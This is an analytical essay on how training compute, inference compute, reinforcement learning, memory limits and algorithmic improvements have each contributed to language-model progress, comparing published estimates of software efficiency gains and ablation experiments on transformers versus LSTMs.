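Inference changes the best way to train a model, because a small model can make more attempts than a large one for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set a budget of 140 billion operations per token, enough for one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or ten by a model with 7 billion. If the large model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and the small one only 5 per cent, the small one still has the better chance overall, because it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Roberts and colleagues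 fitted this trade-off to 106 models and found that the best choice was a far smaller network, trained on far more data, than Chinchilla's proportions imply. They trained some networks this way and confirmed that they did better. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tests were easy, whereas extra attempts help little on problems the small model has almost no chance of solving.

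Training compute still seems to matter among leading models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups models by training compute and finds that the groups with more score higher at any given number of inference tokens. The best scores required a lot of both training compute and inference tokens. Some of the advantage of more training compute may be due to newer methods.

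In a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips, logarithmic returns to longer thinking would be a serious constraint. A lab that makes each automated researcher think ten times as long can run only a tenth as many of them. It can do this once or twice to get better work out of the same model, but it can't keep doing it. The more lasting approach is to train the next model on the best of the long answers, so that it reaches the same conclusions in fewer steps.

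### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learned to use long answers through reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes progress in this stage with an S-shaped curve. In the form given by *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), with R for the score and C for RL compute, it is

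R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. In an invented example, a model with R₀ of 20 per cent, A of 60 per cent and B of 1 scores 40 per cent at C_mid, 56 per cent at ten times that compute, and just under 60 per cent at a hundred times.

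The 2025 study found that different RL methods have different performance ceilings. A developer whose method levels off at 60 per cent can't reach 70 by buying more chips. Effective compute cannot measure this kind of difference between methods. The study's own recipe, ScaleRL, combined only existing techniques, so even the choice among known methods can determine how much a model gains from compute.

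Newer results make it less clear how far ahead performance can be predicted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a plain logarithmic one, in which each multiplication of compute adds a fixed number of points. Both fit the observed runs very well, since most runs end long before the plateau. In mathematics, predictions were highly reliable only up to twice the compute. They varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (also October 2026) predicts performance across up to a hundredfold increase in compute. It studies single agents and converts their results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess, because the raw scores don't rise smoothly. The rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It is not yet known whether language models would look as predictable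 on a similar measure.

At first, developers could expand RL greatly without adding much to total training compute, because RL used so little of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with RL compute equal to 3.75 per cent of what pre-training (the initial training on text) had used. Multiplying the RL compute by ten would have raised the total by only about a third. Multiplying it by ten again would have more than tripled the new total. Some of the rapid progress after 2024 therefore came from increasing RL compute much faster than total compute, which is no longer possible once RL takes up a large share of the total. A trend that includes those years may overstate what ordinary growth in compute can deliver.

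How much of the improvement came from RL is disputed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, argues that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for the gain every time they run the model. By his reading of OpenAI's chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised scores from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

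Epoch AI agrees that the gains from RL come largely with longer chains of reasoning but puts little weight on the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, there are few points to measure a slope from, and better RL methods have since shown more than twice the slope of a common older method, though in much smaller experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave RL more of the credit in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). It guessed that RL explained most of the improvement from o1 to its successor o3, for which OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute.

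These views are closer than they sound. If RL teaches a model to reason productively for 20,000 tokens, a model without that training would waste most of those tokens, and the trained model would lose most of the benefit if it were cut off after 500. How much of the joint gain we credit to each change depends on which we count first, as it did for the developer who changed methods and then scaled up.

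The cost of a given capability may not stay high. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that it falls five- to tenfold a year, though small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than in use. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The overall cost fell threefold in those eight months, even though prices per token rose. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more compute partly because they take on bigger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. If spending rises only in proportion to the size of the task, it doesn't show that progress depends on unsustainable spending.

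RL needs training environments, meaning tasks with a reliable way to score them, as well as compute. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that the supply of useful environments was holding RL back more than compute was. If people have to build the environments by hand, their pace would still limit automated research. If AI systems can build them, the limits are again compute and also how well the systems can judge their own tasks.

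### Memory

An AI chip from the mid-2020s might have about 200 gigabytes of fast memory, read 8 terabytes a second from it, and perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. These figures can be used to estimate when memory becomes the constraint.

A model's parameters must fit in memory before it can run. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. Training takes much more memory. Hoffmann and colleagues kept a second, more precise copy of every parameter, and their optimizer also stored two running averages for each one. With the latest corrections to the parameters included, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes. Six chips could barely hold that, and the intermediate results need memory too.

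Next comes the context, the text the model is working on. A transformer looks back at every earlier token when it produces a new one. To avoid repeating the calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. This cache grows with the text:

cache = 2 × layers × numbers per set × bytes per number × tokens

For each token, Chinchilla's cache holds two sets of 8,192 numbers, the keys and the values, in each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 2.6 megabytes per token. The 60 gigabytes left on the chip can therefore hold about 23,000 tokens, enough for one long document or 23 short conversations. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the cache alone would need 262 gigabytes, almost twice as much as the parameters. One way to shrink the cache is to have groups of eight attention heads, the parts of each layer that draw on earlier text, share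 their keys and values, which cuts it to an eighth of the size.

To produce one token, the chip also has to read all 140 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. A chip serving one user therefore produces at most 57 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators usually serve many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter for all of them after reading it once. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 250 users, but the memory has room for only 23 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Long reasoning makes this worse, since every extra token enlarges the cache and leaves less room for other users. The chip time it needs therefore rises faster than two operations per parameter per token would suggest.

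Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a single model can generate tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a chain of 20,000 tokens takes this chip almost six minutes, however many other chips are working on separate attempts. Splitting the model across several chips helps because each chip reads less from memory, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. A lab with plenty of chips could run a very large number of automated researchers at once and still have to wait for each one to finish a long chain of reasoning.

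A mixture-of-experts model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in compute. Much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small component chooses a few of them for each token, so each token uses only some of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active per token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion in total and 32 billion active. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token requires. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the standard approximation, and a network that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many.

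A model's "size" can now mean its total or its active parameter count, and the two can give very different ratios of training data to size. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio, but 400 per active parameter.

The inactive experts must still be stored in memory. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes, or the memory of seven of the chips above, although it does less arithmetic per token than Chinchilla. Its bandwidth advantage also shrinks as more people use it, because their tokens are routed to different experts and the chips have to read nearly all of them. The design saves arithmetic but needs more memory per operation, so a lab that relied on it during a hardware freeze could run out of memory while its processors were partly idle. A shortage of memory chips could have the same effect even if processors were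 plentiful.

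## What the historical record says about compute and efficiency

Scaling experiments hold the method fixed while compute varies, so they can't show how fast methods have improved. The most direct way to find out is to run old and new methods on the same machines. Computer scientists have done this with SAT solvers, which search for values that make a long logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

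Doing the same for leading language models would mean training old designs with far more compute than was ever used on them. Most researchers therefore study existing models, using each one's release date, estimated training compute and test scores. Some track how the compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time. Others fit a formula that predicts capability from compute and time.

### Tracking a fixed score

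In 2020 OpenAI researchers measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition program of 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in about seven years, according to *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 essay, which means it halved roughly every 16 months.

How much of the improvement is credited to algorithms depends on the target score. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new design looks only slightly better. If the target is hard, the old design might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, and better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates for image recognition could differ by about a factor of ten for this reason.

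The measured efficiency gain also depends on whether one scales the old method up or the new one down, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. The two comparisons give the same result when the methods' lines on a graph of capability against compute are parallel, but not when the new method's line is steeper. In the first section's invented example, the old method needs 100 times as much compute to match a new-method run of 10²⁶ operations, but the new method reduces compute only sixfold when matching an old-method run of 10²² operations.

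MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that another model has already reached. Scher drew lines through the models that reached each level with the least training compute, and found that the requirement fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. His overall guess is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

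Few models fall on each of these lines, so a single unusual release can change the slope a great deal. Ho and colleagues tried the approach as a check in their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the level, with a median of about 10.

### Fitting compute and time together

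For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores at predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let better methods stretch both parameters and data:

loss = A / (N × e^(n × t))^α + B / (D × e^(d × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which a parameter and a token become more useful. The loss floor is missing because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, n + d is the growth rate of effective compute when physical compute is held constant.

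"Algorithmic progress in language models" compared about 90 versions of a formula for predicting a model's loss, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

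At the estimated rate of progress, better methods multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied 58 per cent of the total growth. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and used Shapley values to divide the actual improvement among the factors behind it. Shapley values average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This addresses the problem, raised in the first section, that the credit depends on which factor is counted first, though averaging is itself a convention. By this measure, compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains.

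Compute's share of the improvement was larger in the later comparisons. More parameters and data explain 59 per cent of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012, which reads text one token at a time, to an improved version from 2016. They explain 93 per cent of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, and think compute's share grew because developers had begun spending much more on it.

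The figure of 22,000 comes from compounding a yearly rate over nine years. Nobody has observed a gain that large, or even one of 10,000 times, between two models in this dataset. The transformer, the largest single change measured, was worth about 7 times as much compute, with an interval from 3 to 46. Formulas whose exponents change with time, which would mean that newer methods benefit more from scale, predicted the scores almost as well as formulas with fixed exponents. The data therefore can't show whether the same methods would have helped as much if training runs had stayed small.

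### Estimates from newer models

Loss on Wikipedia text doesn't register much of what developers have since added in later stages of training. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues instead used the capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the methods. To find k they looked within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the sizes in a family share nearly the same methods. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.30 a year, and the gain in compute terms is e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The results for individual families, with their error margins, run from 1 to 50.

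This agrees reasonably well with the overall pace of progress. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, so better methods at constant compute would account for a little over half of that rise. The remaining 0.25 points correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the growth Epoch AI measured separately.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Within two families of open models, a 1 per cent increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 per cent. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Compute would have had to grow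 about 14-fold a year to produce that increase by itself. It grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of 3.5 a year for software, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 37.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed horizon doubling time. METR saw signs that this had shortened to about four months in 2024. With that figure, the same arithmetic gives a software gain of more than 20-fold a year, provided compute still lengthens horizons at the old rate.

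Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed all of these studies in 2026 and estimated software progress at around 10 times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He says his answer might change from day to day. One of his comparisons gives a lower estimate of 2 to 5 times a year, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU.

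| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, slopes within families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, simple regression | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Fixed capability levels, 2023–2025 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
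| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The studies behind these estimates share many models and compute figures, and some researchers, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measurements would be.

### Compute's share of past progress

To turn a rate of software progress into a share, one adds logarithms, as for the invented developer in the first section. If training compute grows c-fold a year and software improves s-fold,

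compute's share = ln(c) / (ln(c) + ln(s))

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, as assumed in the table, and software improves 3-fold, compute's share of the combined growth, measured in natural logarithms, is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59 per cent.

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 15-fold | 59% | 41% |
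| 10 | 50-fold | 41% | 59% |
| 50 | 250-fold | 29% | 71% |

Anson Ho's interval covers the full range of the table. Software is the larger contributor under his central estimate and the smaller one under the older estimate of 3 times a year. Software and compute contribute equally when software improves 5-fold a year, a rate well within the error margins of most of these studies. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to show whether algorithms have historically mattered more than compute.

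Compute's share also depends on the estimated growth rate of compute. In 2018 an OpenAI analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Growth slowed soon afterwards, and a later study put the doubling time for the largest models at about 10 months. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* compares this with an estimate that better image-recognition methods doubled effective compute every 9 months. If the algorithmic rate is held at that value, changing the compute doubling time from 3.4 to 10 months lowers compute's share from 73 to 47 per cent.

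The calculation assumes that compute and software multiply independently, so that each method would have given the same gain at any scale. Suppose instead that software appears to improve 10-fold a year, but half of that improvement, measured in logarithms, comes from methods whose advantage grows as training runs get larger. Without growth in compute, software would have improved only 3.2-fold. If the gains that depend on compute growth are attributed to compute, its share rises from 41 per cent to 71 per cent.

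It also assumes that researchers would have found the same methods without more compute. A commenter on the 2023 essay called this absurd. If chips had stopped improving in 2011, he wrote, researchers would still be using graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory, and nobody would expect them to have developed today's methods at even half the speed. He concluded that a 50 per cent share for compute is only a lower bound on its causal role. He is right about the direction of the error, because faster chips must help research at least somewhat. But better software also caused some of the growth in compute, as when early successes with language models persuaded investors to pay for larger ones.

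### How the estimates can go wrong

Developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues (2025) first estimated the effect of compute from all models together, ignoring release dates. This attributed to compute some of the gains from better methods, and gave an estimate for software progress of 2.7 times a year. When they added release date to the regression, the estimate rose to 20 times a year.

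Looking within a family of models avoids this but leaves very little data, since the three LLaMA families have only four models each. LLaMA 2 implies software progress by a factor of 4 a year, whereas LLaMA 3.1 implies a factor of 20, because k is in the exponent and a modest difference in slope makes a large difference in the result. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but couldn't explain it. Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained every size of LLaMA 3 on the same amount of text, which may be part of the reason. The larger models therefore had too little data for their size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is.

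Another problem is that the 2024 study treats all models from the same date as if they had equally good methods, as Whitfill (2025) observes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Some developers know more than others, and what they know may affect how much compute they use.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score. One laboratory's model scores 50 with 10²⁴ operations. In the same year, a laboratory with better methods uses 10²⁵ operations and scores 65, gaining 10 points from compute and 5 from its methods. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods concludes that tenfold compute adds 15 points. A year later, the better laboratory uses 10²⁶ operations and scores 85. The analyst attributes 15 of the 20 new points to compute and 5 to software,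 and so estimates that the software gain was equivalent to about a doubling of compute. Software actually added 10 points, equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

The error can also make software progress look too fast. If the laboratory with more compute had worse methods and scored only 55 in the starting year, the analyst would think that tenfold compute was worth 5 points. The analyst would then attribute 15 points of the same 20-point rise a year later to software. At 5 points per factor of ten, that is an estimated software gain of 1,000 times a year.

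According to Anson Ho, Whitfill's argument implies that the growth rate in the 2024 study could be as much as nine times too high. If that factor applies to the logarithmic rate, a threefold yearly gain shrinks to about 13 per cent. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Differences between laboratories are large enough to matter. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and by outside estimates reached similar performance with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference between laboratories as a month of progress would give a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

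Distillation makes small models look more efficient than they are, because the usual accounting omits the larger model they learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with only 3 per cent of the compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30 times, but training both models took 103 per cent of the teacher's compute. Training a small model on text written by a larger one creates the same problem. In the 2025 benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled. Including them lowered the main estimate only from a gain of 6 times a year to about 5, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in both versions of the analysis.

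Developers can also train models for the tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capability scores separately from benchmarks that leading laboratories had publicly reported and from those they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is somewhat reassuring about deliberate targeting, but less informative about whether test scores in general overstate progress in ordinary work.

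Developers publish very little about the compute they use after pre-training. The newer studies measure finished models, whose scores reflect reinforcement learning and other post-training, but their compute estimates often omit much of what those stages used. The studies therefore attribute gains from the missing compute to software progress. This error was probably small when reinforcement learning used only a few per cent of total training compute, and has grown since.

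### Similar rates for different things

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that agreement between published rates means much, because he argues that each rate describes something different. He compares the 2024 study's halving time of 8 months with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a fourfold improvement a year (a halving time of 6 months), and with an estimate of a threefold improvement a year (7½ months) from a study of the price of running open models.

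He attributes most of the 8-month figure to the growing advantage of a few scale-dependent methods, as does MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. One reader replied that the 2024 dataset includes models of different sizes from the same years, so the fit could in principle separate better methods from growing scale. The reader accepted that the correlation between compute and time makes this difficult in practice.

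Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some growth in hardware twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity for useful arithmetic. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore it to 60. They might fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60 per cent utilisation would count the same gain twice by adding that improvement. Published figures for large training runs fit this account. Developers reported about 30 per cent in 2019, 46 per cent in 2022 and around 40 per cent for several runs since, despite a great deal of engineering in between.

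Byrnes sees another cause for the 3-fold yearly fall in running costs. When the best models improve, developers can distil them into better small models, which then pass thresholds that used to require a larger model. A reader objected that distillation gives only a one-time benefit. Byrnes answered that the benefit keeps growing as the models being distilled improve. A developer might distil an older model into 100 billion parameters and a newer, better one into 40 billion, and get the same scores from both. The cost of running a model with those scores would fall by more than half, even with no improvement in the distillation method. This kind of progress would slow if the best models stopped improving.

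Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction to model size, have multiplied training efficiency by less than 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), learning algorithms (5), programs better suited to the chips (2.5) and better data (8). Excluding hardware, the software gain is 100-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

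Byrnes's individual factors are plausible guesses, so they can't confirm his story, and he says he has no experience training language models. His low figure also depends on leaving out reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which he treats as a separate category of changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. Readers objected that these methods let a small model match a larger one that lacks them, which is the usual definition of an efficiency gain. They also listed newer techniques that his main source had not tested. These objections don't refute his narrower point that forecasters have no reason to expect the right answer when they apply a rate based on running costs to the training of frontier models.

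### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Since 2012, leading developers have rarely improved their best model without a larger training run. One exception is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but OpenAI did not publish the figure for either model.

On the capability scale from the 2025 benchmark paper, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scores 2.65. The frontier had typically taken about a year to gain that 0.56, and OpenAI did it in six months. If scores rose with training compute at the average rate for LLaMA models, a developer who kept GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times as much compute for the same improvement. The LLaMA 2 rate gives a factor of 16, and the LLaMA 3.1 rate gives more than 100.

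The ECI shows the same rise on a different scale, and the rise has continued. The best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data to September 2026. The earlier benchmark paper dates a speed-up to about April 2024, when the rate of improvement at the frontier roughly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on the paper's own scale. That date is uncertain, because the same statistical test found a speed-up in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. Still, scores clearly kept rising when growth in the largest training runs slowed for a while. This is good evidence against the view that each advance needs a bigger final training run.

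Part of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 comes from inference compute, because GPT-4.5 answers without reasoning first. GPT-5's methods were therefore not necessarily 28 times as efficient. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, had already scored 2.28. GPT-5 improved on that by 0.37 in eight months, which is the frontier's normal pace of 0.55 a year. So much of the apparent jump over GPT-4.5 comes from the move to reasoning models, which a developer can make only once.

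GPT-4.5's compute may have contributed to the later models. Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, the reasoning model between o1 and GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. If it did, and if OpenAI built on o3 or used GPT-4.5 in a similar way for GPT-5, then GPT-4.5's large training run contributed to progress that seemed independent of it.

The final training run also uses only part of a laboratory's research compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant exponential rate from 2018 to 2025. While the company trained GPT-5, it could use the rest of its growing stock of chips to test methods and generate data. A freeze on chips would have restricted that work too, and no leading laboratory has yet had to develop a new generation of models under one.

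## Experiments that take training methods apart

In an ablation experiment, researchers change one thing at a time, whereas historical studies compare finished models that differ in design, data and compute. The researchers take a modern model, swap one component for the version it replaced, train both models, and calculate the component's compute-equivalent gain at a chosen loss. The method takes many training runs, so researchers use models far smaller than commercial models.

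### Small gains from single changes

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They compared versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A modern transformer needs about 10¹⁵ operations to reach that loss. Models at this level predict text very poorly, typically giving the right token a probability of half a per cent.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
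|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm normalisation | LayerNorm normalisation | 1.09 |

Normalisation keeps the numbers that pass between layers in a manageable range. Position encoding marks each token's position in the text, and the activation function sets how strongly each unit responds to its input. SGD is the simplest optimizer, while AdamW adjusts the update size for each parameter. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent. None of these changes halved the compute a model needed.

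Forecasters usually multiply such gains, so methods worth 2 and 3 separately would be worth 6 together. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from separate ablations predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was a standard choice for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The predicted advantage was 21.7 times, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the four small changes, because the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures.

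Gundlach and colleagues think this happens because the parts of a design depend on one another, so removing one part from a modern transformer can hurt performance more than adding that part originally helped. The size of the overlap is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. All four figures are below the predicted products, so multiplying a list of published gains will probably overstate progress.

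Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies for improvements that are hard to test in such small models: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

### The transformer's growing lead

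The missing factor of 290 could come from methods that help more at larger scales. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They used the same web text for both and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each level of compute. With C for training compute, the curves are

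early transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement because its larger exponent makes its advantage over the LSTM grow with compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer run of C operations. Dividing that by C gives the gain, roughly 0.000077 × C^0.328.

| Operations in the transformer run | Gain over an LSTM |
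|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 |
| 10²² | 1,300 |

The transformer's lead slightly more than doubles each time compute rises tenfold. Later refinements had much less effect on how transformers scale. The modern version's exponent is 0.093, only slightly above the early version's.

The other scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan's proportions of parameters and data to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula rather than by experiment. Around 10²⁰ operations, the two rules give nearly the same result. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget they use for 2023, a developer following Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much compute as one following Chinchilla's to get the same result, because the model would have too many parameters for its data. By the same formula, the multiple is about 18 at 10²⁴ operations.

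The estimated total efficiency gain for 2023 is a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's proportions contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla's proportions 3.7, and all the improvements assumed to work equally well at every scale about 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, multiply to about 1,300, or 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. The transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. Over eleven years, the total gain averages a factor of about 2.1 a year, compared with 2.8 in the historical estimate.

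The split of the gain between the transformer and Chinchilla depends partly on how the calculation is set up. The LSTMs in the experiments already had sensible proportions, so the calculation first moves to a transformer with the wrong proportions and then corrects them. It also uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit badly. With the corrected constants, the gain from better proportions is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. This would attribute more of the gain to the transformer but hardly change the combined gain of about 1,300.

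### Extrapolating from tiny runs

The largest of these training runs used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Over that range, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

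They also varied the exponent without requiring the curve to fit any measurement, which gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million. That range isn't credible, because the altered curves no longer match the experiments. But even the narrower range spans almost a factor of 100, and since it includes 22,000, the small runs can't show whether the historical estimate was too high. The conclusion about where the gains came from is more secure, because the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the progress in every version.

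The curves fit the measurements closely, so the larger risk is that the LSTMs were not as good as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published little about large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each design. They also dropped an older practice of randomly switching off parts of an LSTM during training, after a test in which removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Since one choice mattered that much, another might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the transformer's lead at large scale.

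Translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer provide a rough check on the fitted curves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate the transformer's gain in training efficiency. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of roughly 23 times. A larger transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ performed about as well as a group of rival models trained with 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of roughly 52 times. The fitted curves predict gains of about 90 and 175 times at the same scales.

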